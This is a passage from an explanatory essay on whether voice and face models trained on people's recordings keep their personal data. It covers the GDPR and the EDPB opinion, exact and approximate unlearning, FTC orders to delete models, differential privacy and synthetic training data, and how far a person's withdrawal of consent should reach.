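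The EDPB gives a generative model fine-tuned on one person's voice recordings to mimic them as an example of a model that cannot be anonymous. If the company had built a "Maria" voice, the GDPR would clearly apply to it. A general voice cloner is harder to classify. In one passage the EDPB says that an anonymous model's output must not relate to the people in the training data, and a clone of Maria obviously relates to her. But the opinion is about data that people can extract from a model, and in Kim and colleagues' experiment the likeness came almost entirely from the user's input. The ability to clone Maria therefore probably does not, on its own, make the weights her personal data. A reliable membership test would be stronger evidence, since it would reveal that she was in the training set, and the EDPB lists membership inference among the attacks that developers might test for.

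The opinion leaves out the rules on special category data, so it does not settle whether weights can be biometric data. Weights from which someone could recover a usable template probably would be, because they result from technical processing and allow identification. The argument is weaker for weights that reveal only that a voice was in the training set. It could still succeed, because a test that reveals this in effect confirms that the person in the tester's recordings is one of the speakers in the training data.

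The EDPB also said that a regulator can fine a developer that trained a model unlawfully, or order it to erase some of the data, the whole dataset or the model itself, depending on what is proportionate. But if the developer makes the model anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to running it, and the original violation should not affect its later use. A company could therefore break the law during training, pay a fine and keep an anonymous model it would not otherwise have had, unless the regulator ordered the model's erasure.

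### Retraining without one person

The surest way to remove Maria's influence is to train a new model without her recordings, but few companies could afford to do this for every request. In *Machine Unlearning* (2021), Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues proposed a method that requires less retraining, called SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training). The developer splits the data into shards, trains a separate model on each, and combines the models' answers, for example by majority vote. When someone withdraws, the developer retrains only the models whose shards contained that person's data. To save more time, the developer can add each shard's data in slices and keep a copy of the model before each slice. Retraining then starts from the last copy made before the person's data was added. This is exact unlearning, because no model in the new system was trained on the withdrawn data.

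Suppose the company has 20 equal shards. If all 30 of Maria's recordings are in one shard, it has to retrain one model out of 20, or 5% of the system. If it scattered the recordings at random, the chance that a given shard contains none of them is (19/20)³⁰, or about 21%. The expected number of affected shards is

20 × (1 − (19/20)³⁰) ≈ 15.7

The company would therefore have to retrain about 16 models, nearly 80% of the system, to remove one narrator. Even if each person's data were in a single, randomly assigned shard, requests from 20 people would together affect about 13 shards.

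To keep each person in one shard, the developer has to know who is speaking in every recording. This is easy with hired narrators, but with scraped podcasts the developer would have to run speaker recognition on everyone, creating voice templates of people who never agreed to it, so that removing their data later would take less retraining. Each model is also trained on only a twentieth of the data, which usually makes it less accurate. Voting suits a system that chooses among a few emotions, but there is no obvious way for 20 models to vote on a sentence of speech.

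Exact unlearning would also disappoint Maria if she withdrew to stop people from cloning her voice. A system that hasn't trained on her can imitate her almost as well as one that has, as Kim and colleagues showed with their retrained model.

### Is the influence really gone?

Approximate unlearning adjusts the finished model instead of retraining it from scratch. In one common approach, the developer trains the model to fit the withdrawn data worse while continuing ordinary training on the rest. The developer aims for a model much like one that never used the withdrawn data, but usually has no guarantee of achieving this.

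Kim and colleagues' targeted method reduced the similarity for the ten speakers to about the level between two different people and barely affected other voices, which is what Maria might want. It may not work as well on other speech models. When Lee and colleagues rebuilt it on another model, it lowered similarity only from 0.657 to 0.510 after 430 hours of training on two graphics processors.

The 2026 survey *Multimodal Unlearning Across Vision, Language, Video, and Audio* describes speaker similarity as a common measure of whether a speech model has unlearned someone. By this measure, targeted unlearning succeeded and retraining without the ten speakers failed, although only retraining certainly removed the influence of their recordings. Speaker similarity measures whether a model still imitates a person, not whether that person's recordings still influence it. Kim and colleagues' method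 also worked on someone whose recordings had never been in the training data.

Research from 2026 gives several reasons to doubt that approximate unlearning removes the influence itself:

- Yong, Ong and Chan (2026), in *Erased, but Not Gone*, compared unlearned models with models retrained from scratch. The unlearned models' outputs often looked right, but their internal numbers still differed from those of the retrained models. In many cases this created a risk that someone could recover the deleted information with a little further training.
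- *The Unseen Threat* (2026) reports that unlearned models can still recognise slightly altered versions of the deleted examples, even when they treat the originals as a retrained model would.
- Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Deletion You Can Check*, audited three methods on a small language model, and none passed. They also showed that a membership score near chance proves little unless a retrained model scores near chance on the same test. On one of their two benchmarks, the retrained model did not.

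These experiments make it hard to accept a company's unsupported claim that it has "unlearned" Maria, although they did not test voice models and so do not prove that the same methods fail on speech. *Towards Privacy-Preserving ASR* (2026) sets out a better check for speech recognition. It tests the unlearned model on new recordings of the speakers who have withdrawn and compares the results with those of a retrained model. Maria wants the company to remove her voice as well as the 30 files, so new recordings are the right test. This check requires the expensive retraining that approximate unlearning was supposed to avoid, though a developer could validate its method on a smaller model first.

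A company can also block a request to imitate someone's voice without changing the model's weights. Lee and colleagues keep a list of embeddings of people who have opted out. When a user supplies one of those people's voices, the software finds the direction in which the model's internal values differ from an average over 30 other speakers, then subtracts that direction. This needs no training and works for people who were never in the data, but for them it lowered the similarity to their voices only from 0.668 to 0.488. Anyone who can download the model can also run it without the block.

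The list creates a consent problem, since Maria has to let the company keep a template of her voice so that it can refuse to imitate her. She may reasonably accept this if the company uses the template for nothing else. Blocking can also affect people who never opted out. Someone who has lost her voice and wants a synthetic replacement might be refused because she used to sound like Maria.

### Orders to destroy models

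American regulators have sometimes avoided the question of what the weights contain by ordering a company to delete the whole model. The first such order over face recognition concerned Everalbum, which ran the photo storage app Ever. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that the company had told users it would apply face recognition only if they switched it on, but that many users had it on by default and could not switch it off. According to Akin Gump's *FTC Requires Company to Delete Proprietary Algorithm*, the FTC also alleged that Everalbum had kept the photos of people who deactivated their accounts. The company neither admitted nor denied this.

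The settlement, which the FTC announced in January 2021, required Everalbum to delete the photos, the face embeddings and the models it had developed with them. The company paid no fine but had to get users' express consent before using their faces to develop new face recognition, according to Crowell & Moring's *FTC Sharpens Focus on Biometrics with Facial Recognition Settlement*. Commissioner Rohit Chopra wrote that Everalbum had to "forfeit the fruits of its deception", in a statement quoted in World Privacy Forum's *FTC proposes precedent setting face recognition settlement*. He noted that the FTC had previously let companies keep algorithms built with improperly obtained data.

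The FTC used the remedy again in 2023, when it required Ring, Amazon's camera company, to delete models derived from customers' videos that Ring staff had unlawfully reviewed. It also required the pharmacy chain Rite Aid to delete the images from its face recognition system and any algorithms developed with them.

The agency did not apply it in the OkCupid case in March 2026. OkCupid, a dating site, had given about three million users' photos to the face recognition company Clarifai in 2014, contrary to its privacy policy. The settlement bars OkCupid and its owner from misrepresenting how they handle personal data, including biometrics, according to Biometric Update's *FTC order bars OkCupid from misleading users about biometric data sharing*. The settlement included no fine and did not require Clarifai to delete anything, according to Riverfront Times' *Your 2014 OkCupid Profile Might Be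 Powering Facial Recognition Tech*.

On 7 April, Clarifai certified to the FTC that it had deleted the OkCupid photos, and it says it also deleted the models trained on them, according to The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026). The FTC had not accused it of wrongdoing. This went further than the settlement required, but it came 12 years after the transfer and cannot undo anything customers did with the models in the meantime.

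Destroying a model makes most sense when improperly obtained data made up much of its training set, as at Everalbum. It takes away the profit from deception without requiring anyone to prove what the weights contain. The Illinois plaintiffs want a similar order against Google, which would be much harsher if their recordings were a tiny part of its training data. The order would be easier to justify if Google also lacked permission for most of the other recordings.

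### Training that keeps less

Since removal is so uncertain, developers have good reason to limit what a model can retain in the first place. Differential privacy is the only approach here with a mathematical guarantee. Take two datasets, D and D′, that differ by one recording. A training method M is differentially private if, for every set S of possible models,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

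The numbers ε and δ limit how much one recording can change the likely result, and smaller values protect people better. The developer limits how far each recording can move the weights at each step of training and adds random noise. When Cai and colleagues fine-tuned a speech model this way with ε at 4 or 10, the AUC of their tests fell to between 0.52 and 0.54. Just ending the fine-tuning early left the AUC at 0.90 for speakers.

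The formal guarantee is much looser than this result suggests. With ε at 4, including a recording could make some outcomes about 55 times as likely (e⁴), and with ε at 10 about 22,000 times. If the guarantee covers one recording and Maria supplied 30, her protection is weaker still, so the developer should define the guarantee per person. The noise also tends to make generated speech worse, an effect Cai and colleagues warn of but did not measure.

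Federated training leaves recordings on users' own devices, which greatly reduces the harm if stored data is stolen. But the weight changes that the devices send can still reveal information, and the finished model can memorise recordings as it would after ordinary training. Developers often add differential privacy to reduce these risks, but it lowers the model's quality. Phones are also slow and often offline, and a developer who cannot see the data has trouble finding mistakes in it. A user still has to agree to the training, and her permission does not cover a friend whose voice her phone picks up.

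Synthetic faces and voices avoid using real people's recordings directly. In *DigiFace-1M* (2023), Gwangbin Bae and colleagues trained a face recognition system on computer-rendered faces. It reached 96.2% accuracy on a standard test, compared with over 99.8% for systems trained on millions of real photographs, so it made roughly 19 times as many errors. Adding real photographs to the training data, few enough that developers could reasonably collect them with consent, closed most of the gap.

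If a generator produces the synthetic data, developers also have to ask whose faces or voices trained the generator. One trained on scraped portraits still has a consent problem, and it may reproduce some of those portraits. Rendering faces from scans of volunteers avoids this.

None of the three methods answers an objection to the purpose of a model, such as Maria's reluctance to help build her own replacement.

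### How far should withdrawal reach?

On one view, a right to withdraw consent means little unless it also applies to models trained on the person's data. A company that deletes someone's files but keeps selling a model trained on them retains most of their value. The GDPR supports this view where a model contains personal data. Under Article 17, someone who withdraws consent can demand erasure if the company has no other legal basis for keeping the data, and this includes data stored in the model's weights.

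Withdrawal could instead end only future use. Under Article 7(3) of the GDPR, withdrawing consent does not make earlier processing unlawful. Similarly, when a participant leaves a study, researchers do not normally have to retract published results. Retraining a model to remove one person's data among thousands can also be expensive and change almost nothing. Sony's FHIBE avoids most of this conflict because developers use its photographs for testing, not training.

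How far Maria's withdrawal should extend depends on what the model retains. If someone could extract her recordings or a usable template of her voice, her withdrawal should apply to the model. If users can clone her voice only by supplying a sample, retraining would do little to protect her. She needs a right not to be imitated, as do people who never contributed a recording. If her recordings have only a diffuse influence on the model, the company can fairly stop only future use of them, as long as it told her beforehand that withdrawal would not change a finished model.

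Withdrawing consent for future use should also keep a person's data out of the next model. Companies replace their models often, so they could leave Maria's recordings out of the next version and promise to retire the old one by a fixed date. Doing so would cost far less than retraining on demand. It would not work for a model whose weights the company has published, because copies would keep circulating, as they did with the withdrawn face datasets. Companies should therefore ask people separately, before training starts, whether they consent to the publication of a model trained on their data.

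Limiting withdrawal to future use is fair only to people who gave permission. A podcaster whose recordings a company scraped never consented, so the company cannot argue that she accepted the finished model as final. She has a stronger claim than Maria to retraining or compensation, even if nobody can find her voice in the model's weights.
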